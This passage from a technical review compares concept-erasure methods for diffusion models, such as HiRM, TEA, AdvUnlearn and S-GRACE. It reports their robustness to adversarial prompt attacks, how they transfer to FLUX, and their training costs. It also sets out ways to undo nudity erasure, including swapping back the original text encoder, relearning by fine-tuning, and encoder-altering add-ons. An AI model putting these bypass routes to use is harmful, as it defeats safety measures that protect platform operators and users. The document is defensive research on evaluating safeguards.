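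Still, the encoder lost much of its protection when it was moved to FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, none of the short Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against HiRM-R. T5 is a likely cause, since it still passes a full description of the nude to FLUX's denoiser. On the ordinary prompts of I2P, the transplant reduced nudity by only 28%. But ESD reduced it by only 35% on those prompts, even though it had changed the denoiser, so T5 can't be the whole explanation. Retesting with the concept erased from both encoders would show how much T5 matters.

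Diff-QuickFix transferred less well. It reduced the success of short Ring-A-Bell prompts by 35% and had almost no effect on I2P. Lee and colleagues conclude that erasing a concept in CLIP does not guarantee that the encoder will transfer well to other models.

Lee and colleagues also tried the HiRM-R encoder in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose U-Net had been customised to make images more attractive. The customisation used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. In the published examples, the encoder removed dogs while leaving cats and lakes intact, and removed frogs while leaving rabbits and the sea. MACE, which erases concepts in the U-Net, removed the dog but also the cat. UCE kept the cat but changed its pose. These examples suggest that an erased encoder can work with a customised U-Net, but they come without success rates.

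### TEA's CLIP and T5 encoders in FLUX

Farashah and colleagues replaced both text encoders in FLUX.1-dev, CLIP-L and T5-XXL, and left its denoiser unchanged. The replacements came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose three encoders they had already trained with TEA. Two of those three have the same architectures as FLUX's encoders. Unlike in the HiRM transplant, no text passed through an unaltered encoder.

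| Prompts | Original FLUX | FLUX with TEA's encoders | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 12.20% | 82% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 33% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 77% |
| Average | 66.24% | 24.51% | 63% |

DES left a higher average of 31.78%. The gap between the two methods comes mostly from Ring-A-Bell, on which DES scored 65.82%.

Some of the attacks that were counted as successful using NudeNet had produced only clothed people. Farashah and colleagues therefore scored the same images again with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to classify whether an image is safe. They counted an attack as successful only if LlavaGuard classified the image as unsafe because of nudity or sexual content.

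| Prompts | Original, NudeNet | Original, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

The transplant looks more effective with LlavaGuard, the second judge. The average fell from 26.33% to 5.86%, a relative drop of 78% instead of 63%, though Ring-A-Bell still succeeds about one time in six.

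The disagreement also makes it unclear how often the original model produced nudity. On MMA's prompts, NudeNet found nudity in nearly six times as many of that model's pictures as LlavaGuard did. The clothed examples show that NudeNet raises false alarms, but LlavaGuard could also be missing real nudity. A sample labelled by people would show how often each classifier is wrong. Farashah and colleagues did not score DES with LlavaGuard, so the evidence for TEA's lead over DES in FLUX comes from NudeNet alone.

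They also report no FID or CLIP score for this transplant. The published pictures look coherent but don't show how much the new encoders affect harmless prompts. The evidence on that point is stronger for HiRM's transplant.

The two FLUX experiments can't show whether HiRM or TEA transfers better. The unmodified FLUX model produced nudity on 25.40% of MMA's prompts in one study and 67.90% in the other, although both used a NudeNet threshold of 0.45 for that set. Both studies also relied on ready-made attack prompts. Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk against the Stable Diffusion models with the new encoder in place, and doing the same with FLUX would be a more demanding test.

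### Training a method again on a new model

TEA's average ASR of 7.49% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from encoders trained for that model, so it shows that the training procedure works on a newer architecture. It doesn't show whether the encoder from version 1.4 would work there.

The same applies to S-GRACE on SDXL. Yin and colleagues trained SDXL's CLIP-L encoder anew, using SDXL's own U-Net to find the adversarial embeddings, and left CLIP-bigG unchanged. Across the 4,703 I2P prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 11.33% to 5.42%, compared with 10.27% for ESD. The CLIP score dropped from 0.359 to 0.357. Training one of the two encoders roughly halved the share of images with nudity on ordinary prompts, but Yin and colleagues leave open whether training both would do better.

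To transplant a trained encoder into a new model, a developer only has to copy a file and run the tests again, whereas retraining the encoder means finding suitable settings, which may differ between models. When Farashah and colleagues moved TEA from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5, they raised the CLIP encoders' learning rate fivefold and used a still higher rate for T5.

### Combining an erased encoder with an erased denoiser

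Since the encoder and denoiser are separate parts, a developer can erase the concept in both. Lee and colleagues added the HiRM-R encoder to FLUX models whose denoisers had already been trained to erase nudity. In the model trained with ESD, the success rate of short Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 41.05% to 12.63%, and the CLIP score barely changed, from 0.307 to 0.306.

They describe the combined effect as synergistic, meaning that it is larger than the two defences' separate effects would suggest. A rough check is to multiply the separate effects. In unmodified FLUX, the HiRM-R encoder reduced the success rate of short Ring-A-Bell prompts from 88.42% to 37.89%, or 43% of its original value. The same proportional reduction in the ESD model would lower the rate from 41.05% to about 17.6%. The table compares such estimates with the measured rates.

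| Denoiser method | Ring-A-Bell alone | Expected with HiRM-R | Measured | MMA alone | Expected with HiRM-R | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.05% | 17.6% | 12.63% | 7.10% | 2.7% | 3.30% |
| CA | 11.58% | 5.0% | 3.16% | 3.20% | 1.2% | 4.40% |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% | 12.6% | 3.16% | 6.60% | 2.5% | 2.50% |

On Ring-A-Bell, all three combinations beat the estimate, EraseAnything by a wide margin. ESD also beat it clearly on the longest prompts, with 4.21% instead of an expected 16.5%. None beat the estimate on MMA, where EraseAnything matched it, ESD came close, and adding the encoder to CA didn't help at all. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from only one kind of attack, though adding the encoder helped in most cases.

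The two parts can also erase different concepts, as in the pairing of a HiRM nudity encoder with SPEED's celebrity erasure described earlier. Both erasures still worked in Lee and colleagues' tests. A classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 3.64% of pictures, about the same as the 3.46% with SPEED alone, and MMA's success rate at producing nudity was 1.70%.

Combining two erased encoders is harder, because both would occupy the same place in the model. Someone with separate encoders for nudity and Van Gogh's style would have to merge their weights or train a new encoder for both. Lee and colleagues tested merging by averaging separately trained additions for six painting styles. The merged encoder suppressed the six styles in 88.33% of cases, but a classifier recognised other styles in only 65.56% of pictures, compared with about 90% when HiRM erased a single style. Objects were hardly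 affected, at 98.80%.

### Putting the original encoder back

Users can restore the erased concept by putting the original encoder back, which is as easy as installing the trained one and requires no training or adversarial prompt. The original is usually easy to find because developers build on published versions of CLIP and T5.

This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone who wants the unerased model can download it. The danger is greater when a company releases a new model whose unerased version has never been public. If the company erases a concept by training only the text encoder, the released denoiser can still produce the concept, and a standard CLIP encoder may be enough to bring it out. Erasing the concept from the denoiser would prevent this, although someone could still try to restore the concept by fine-tuning.

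Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls, where users can't swap the text encoder directly. Even there, the operator has to keep users from changing the encoder indirectly. For example, if customers can upload their own add-ons, an add-on that alters the encoder could weaken or undo the erasure.

Later fine-tuning is a less obvious risk. In a relearning attack, someone recovers the erased concept by training the model on a small amount of data. Farashah and colleagues leave testing TEA against this to future work. TEA's nudity encoder differs from the original by only about 16 small updates. A similarly short training run might reverse them, although a small change in the weights isn't necessarily easy to undo.

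Fine-tuning only the denoiser could also bring the concept back, even with the trained encoder in place. Given enough captioned nudes, the denoiser could learn to associate nudity with whatever embeddings the encoder produces for those captions. If TEA had made "nude woman" and "woman in a dress" indistinguishable, the denoiser might draw nudity for both.

Harmless customisation deserves testing too. If AdvUnlearn's encoder protected DreamShaper so poorly because the denoiser had been fine-tuned, an operator could weaken the same protection by fine-tuning a hosted model for better-looking pictures. The LoRA examples from Lee and colleagues are more encouraging, but they cover animals, not nudity, and include no attacks.

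## Timing: what the training costs and how it has been made cheaper

Erasing a single concept with AdvUnlearn takes most of a day on one graphics card. Zhang and colleagues timed the training of their nudity-erasing encoder on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, with the standard 30 attack steps per iteration and with the one-step attack. The table shows their times per iteration multiplied by 1,000, the number of iterations in a full run.

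| Attack steps | Seconds per iteration | Hours for 1,000 iterations | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78.57 | 21.8 | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| 1 | 12.13 | 3.4 | 28.87% | 19.92 |

At the standard setting, training encoders for all six concepts one after another would take about five and a half days. Tuning takes more time, because each new value of the retain weight requires its own run.

### Where the time goes

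Suppose every attack step takes the same time $b$, and the rest of an iteration takes a fixed time $a$. The two measurements then give

$$a+30b=78.57,\qquad a+b=12.13.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $29b = 66.44$, so an attack step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the iteration takes about 9.8 seconds. Thirty steps take 69 seconds, or 87% of the iteration. Cutting the attack to one step does not shorten the other 9.8 seconds, so training becomes 6.5 times faster, not 30 times. Training without the attack would still take 2.7 hours.

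Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack with $K$ steps typically makes training take nearly $K$ times as long. By the estimate here, however, 30 steps make AdvUnlearn training take only eight times as long, because the rest of each iteration already takes a long time.

Each attack step is slow because the model has to run denoising steps before it can compute a gradient. According to Yin and colleagues, AdvUnlearn runs part of the denoising process at every attack step to generate a new noisy latent of the concept. With a 50-step sampler and a random noise level, this takes about 25 denoising steps on average. Generating these latents probably takes up most of the attack time.

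Yin and colleagues also timed AdvUnlearn themselves, measuring 950 minutes for the attacks and 220 for the weight updates, or 19.5 hours in all. They count 800 attacks, although Algorithm 1 runs one in each of the 1,000 iterations. A warm-up of 200 iterations without attacks would explain the difference. At 30 steps per attack, the 950 minutes cover 24,000 steps of about 2.4 seconds each, very close to the estimate from the A6000.

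In the same comparison, ESD takes 40 minutes, also for 1,000 updates. AdvUnlearn's updates take 180 minutes longer than that, even excluding the attacks. Much of the extra time probably comes from the retain loss, which needs predictions from both the trained and the original model for five harmless prompts per iteration.

Farashah and colleagues report a lower total of about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. They trained TEA on an A100, a faster data-centre card, but do not say which card the AdvUnlearn figure comes from. Faster hardware could explain the difference.

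### One attack step instead of 30

Training with the one-step attack may reduce robustness only slightly, since the 8-point rise in ASR is within sampling error (95% interval −2 to 18). Even the higher ASR is less than half the 64.79% that AdvUnlearn reached on the U-Net with 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues report no CLIP score for the one-step encoder, so it is unclear whether part of the difference comes from weaker erasure and better fidelity, as it did with a higher retain weight.

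Much of the benefit may come from varying the context around the word "nudity" rather than from the search. If the one-step variant uses the standard step size of 0.001, each number in the prefix moves by only 0.001 from its random start. The encoder would then be training against mostly random prefixes, yet it ends up nearly as robust as with more steps. Training with random prefixes and no attack steps would test this explanation, and at about 9.8 seconds per iteration the run would take less than three hours on the same card.

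### A small encoder still needs the large U-Net

The text encoder has about a seventh as many weights as the U-Net, but training it with AdvUnlearn takes more than a seventh of the compute because every gradient still passes through the U-Net.

By a rule of thumb for neural networks, training the text encoder instead of the U-Net reduces the compute per gradient by at most about a third. The rule is that running a network forwards, computing derivatives for its inputs, and computing derivatives for its weights each take roughly one unit of compute. Training the U-Net requires all three, so each gradient takes three units. Training the encoder through a frozen U-Net skips the U-Net's weight derivatives, so each gradient takes two units plus a small amount for the encoder itself.

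Even this saving applies only to the outer update. The inner attack doesn't need derivatives for the weights, so it takes almost the same time whether the update changes the U-Net or the encoder. Generating the latents also takes the same time. Since the attack accounts for 87% of an iteration's time, training the encoder instead of the U-Net barely shortens the iteration.

Training the text encoder takes less memory than training the U-Net. For each trained weight, the Adam optimiser uses a gradient and two running averages, which together take 12 bytes at 32-bit precision. The total is about 10.3 GB for the U-Net and 1.5 GB for the encoder. When only the encoder is trained, the GPU still has to hold the U-Net and its intermediate results.

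The smaller network may also need fewer iterations, but Zhang and colleagues give no training times for their comparison of the two components. Cutting training time much further requires running the U-Net far less often, or not at all.

### S-GRACE: a cheaper attack and an erasure loss without the U-Net

Yin and colleagues designed S-GRACE to keep the inner attack but make it cheap. Their method erases a concept in 4 minutes.

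#### Why a few noise samples give a poor attack

An adversarial embedding should make the erased model denoise any picture of the concept, at any noise level. The ideal attack loss is an average over many noisy latents, but computing that average at every step would take too long. AdvUnlearn uses one new latent per step, while R.A.C.E keeps the same latent for the whole search. Keeping the same latent is faster, but the resulting embedding may fit that latent and work poorly on most others.

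Suppose one embedding gives prediction errors of 0.2 and 0.8 on two latents, while another gives 0.4 on both. The second has the lower average error, but a search that uses only the first latent would choose the first embedding.

Yin and colleagues measured the effect on three ESD models, in which nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, respectively, had been partly erased. They ran each kind of search for 10 steps, generated 100 pictures from the resulting embeddings, and used CLIP to score how closely the pictures matched a description of the concept. A higher score means a better attack.

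| Latents used in 10 steps | CLIP score, nudity | CLIP score, average of three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 per step) | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| 10 (one per step, as in AdvUnlearn) | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| 1, with S-GRACE's guidance | 0.234 | 0.247 |

Using fewer latents weakened the attack on average. For Van Gogh's style, though, one latent per step did as well as ten.

#### Guiding the attack with the text encoder

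S-GRACE uses a single latent and adds a term that keeps the adversarial embedding close in meaning to the concept. For a concept prompt $c$ and an attacked prompt $a$, the search minimises

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t|a)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos(\tau_0(c),\tau_0(a))\big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise to predict, $\tau_0$ is the original text encoder and $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose one candidate has a noise error of 0.50 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the concept, while another has an error of 0.53 and a similarity of 0.8. The totals are 0.58 and 0.55, so the search picks the second, even though its noise error on this latent is slightly higher.

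The guidance raised the average CLIP score from 0.238 to 0.247, almost as high as with a new latent at every step. This test somewhat favours the guidance, because both the added term and the score use CLIP. Yin and colleagues also measured how similar the pictures were to those from the 100-latent attack. The guidance helped much less there, raising the similarity from 0.606 to 0.614, while a new latent at every step gave 0.644.

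#### Erasing without the U-Net

After the search, S-GRACE changes the encoder using only text embeddings. With $P$ attacked prompts $a_i$, $Q$ harmless anchor prompts $b_j$ and the trained encoder $\tau_\psi$, the loss is

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big\{1+\cos\big(\tau_0(c),\tau_\psi(a_i)\big)+\alpha\big[1-\cos\big(\tau_0(a_i),\tau_\psi(a_i)\big)\big]\Big\}+\frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\|\tau_0(b_j)-\tau_\psi(b_j)\|_2^2.$$

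The term with $c$ pushes each attacked prompt's new embedding away from the concept. The $\alpha$ term keeps the embedding near its original position, so the prompt produces something related to the concept instead of nonsense. The $\beta$ term preserves the anchors, which are keywords from GPT-4 that often appear alongside the concept but are unrelated to it.

The terms with $c$ and $\alpha$ conflict because the guidance has made the attacked prompts resemble the concept. If we ignore the anchors and allow the new embedding to point in any direction, the best one points along $\alpha v-u$, where $u$ and $v$ are the original directions of the concept and the attacked prompt. With $\alpha=1.2$ and a similarity of 0.8 between $u$ and $v$, the new embedding is almost at right angles to the concept (similarity −0.06). With a starting similarity of 0.95, its similarity to the concept is still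 0.35. If $u$ and $v$ are identical, the loss is lowest when the encoder erases nothing, so the attack has to be close to the concept but not too close.

#### Counting the steps

S-GRACE runs four rounds. Each round finds eight adversarial embeddings, using 10 attack steps for each, and then updates the encoder 50 times with 16 anchors. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1.2, and the encoder's learning rate is 0.00001.

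| | AdvUnlearn | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial embeddings | 1,000 (or 800) | 32 |
| Attack steps | 30,000 (or 24,000) | 320 |
| Encoder updates | 1,000 | 200 |
| Attack time | 950 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Update time | 220 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

The times come from Yin and colleagues, who count 800 embeddings for AdvUnlearn. By that count, S-GRACE takes 75 times fewer attack steps than AdvUnlearn. Each step is also about ten times faster, which fits the explanation that AdvUnlearn spends most of the attack generating latents, since S-GRACE generates one latent for every 10 steps. An encoder update takes about 0.8 seconds in S-GRACE and 13 seconds in AdvUnlearn, because the S-GRACE loss doesn't involve the U-Net.

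#### What the ablation supports

Yin and colleagues changed one setting at a time for nudity and attacked each encoder with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Change from the default | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change ($\lambda=0.1$) | 12.68% | 0.294 | 15.01 |
| No guidance ($\lambda=0$) | 73.94% | 0.312 | 13.36 |
| Stronger guidance ($\lambda=0.5$) | 37.32% | 0.310 | 11.98 |
| No $\alpha$ term | 0.00% | 0.160 | 91.12 |
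| No $\beta$ term | 0.00% | 0.167 | 87.27 |
| 16 embeddings per round | 11.97% | 0.292 | 15.96 |
| Anchors from Llama 3 | 23.94% | 0.294 | 15.26 |

Without guidance, the ASR was about as high as for ESD on the U-Net. The CLIP score was also almost the same as the original model's 0.313, so this encoder may hardly have changed. A lower $\alpha$ might have made it erase more. A test that isolates the value of the guidance would need the other weights adjusted until the CLIP scores with and without guidance matched.

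Stronger guidance also made the encoder easier to attack. Yin and colleagues attribute this to worse adversarial embeddings. Another possible reason, based on the erasure loss, is that attacked prompts too close to the concept provide little training signal for the encoder to move them.

Removing the $\alpha$ or $\beta$ term ruined the model's images, so the ASR of 0% in those rows has no practical value. Doubling the number of embeddings stopped only one more attack out of 142. The anchors mattered more. The attack succeeded on 34 prompts with Llama 3's keywords and 18 with GPT-4's, so the 4-minute method still depends on a well-chosen list of words.

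### Training times of other methods

The next table lists the times that Yin and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues published.

| Method | Part changed | Attacks during training | Yin and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 19.5 hours | 15 hours |
| Receler | U-Net | Yes | 90 minutes | Not listed |
| R.A.C.E | U-Net | Yes | 72 minutes | Not listed |
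| CPE | U-Net | Yes | 54 minutes | Not listed |
| STEREO | U-Net | Yes | 40 minutes | Not listed |
| ESD | U-Net | No | 40 minutes | 42 minutes |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | Yes | 4 minutes | Not listed |
| DES | Text encoder | No | Not listed | 90 seconds |
| TEA | Text encoder | No | Not listed | 5 seconds |
| RECE | U-Net | Yes | 3 seconds | Not listed |

Yin and colleagues do not name their graphics card, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the gap between 5 seconds and 15 hours is too large to be due to the card. TEA is fast because it makes only about 16 updates and never runs the U-Net. Its 5 seconds presumably exclude the time a language model takes to write the 250 prompt pairs. DES is also fast, but Farashah and colleagues note that its large codebook uses a lot of memory.

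Four methods that train the U-Net against attacks finish in 40 to 90 minutes, so adversarial training doesn't have to take a day, even on a network larger than the text encoder. R.A.C.E found 1,000 adversarial embeddings in 30 minutes, or 1.8 seconds each, while AdvUnlearn needed 71 seconds for each of its 800. This difference in time comes mainly from how each method searches for the embeddings rather than which part of the model it trains.

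HiRM is another encoder method that needs little compute and memory. To erase nudity, its random-target version makes only 50 passes over a single prompt. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of memory use when erasing styles and objects, HiRM needed 1.60 GB, which would fit on a modest consumer graphics card, while ESD needed 16.30 GB and EraseDiff 28.92 GB.

Once training takes only seconds, testing takes longer than training. Generating the 10,000 images that Zhang and colleagues used for FID takes 5.6 hours at two seconds per image. Attacking the model adds time because UnlearnDiffAtk runs a separate search for every prompt.

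#### The cost at generation time

A trained text encoder has the same size and structure as the one it replaces, so generating a picture takes no longer. Some methods that need little or no training make every picture slower to generate. Farashah and colleagues report that generation takes about 1.2 times as long with GLoCE and 1.5 times as long with SAFREE, which adjusts each prompt's embedding as the model runs.

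For a busy service, the extra time to generate each picture can matter more than the training time. If a picture normally takes two seconds, GLoCE adds 0.4 seconds. After about 200,000 pictures, the added time would equal AdvUnlearn's 21.8 hours of training. TEA and S-GRACE avoid both the long training and the slower generation.

### Whether fast training still needs an inner attack

TEA and DES trained without an inner attack and matched AdvUnlearn on ready-made attack prompts, and TEA did so with a tiny fraction of the computation. As with SafeText, TEA's varied training prompts may take the place of the attack. If so, AdvUnlearn's attack works partly by generating variety, which a language model can write in advance with less computation.

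In S-GRACE's ablation, by contrast, robustness depended heavily on the quality of the attack. This shows that a poor attack works badly with this particular loss, but not that an attack is necessary, because Yin and colleagues didn't test a version trained on ordinary concept prompts instead of adversarial embeddings.

An inner attack is more likely to justify its training time as a defence against CCE, which optimises a token embedding using pictures of the concept. S-GRACE, trained with 32 quick attacks, and AdvUnlearn, trained with about 1,000 slower ones, both remained vulnerable to CCE. STEREO resisted it after spending 33 minutes searching with CCE itself and 7 minutes erasing what it found. Farashah and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did not run CCE against TEA or HiRM, so their results don't show whether these two faster methods resist the attack to which AdvUnlearn was most vulnerable.
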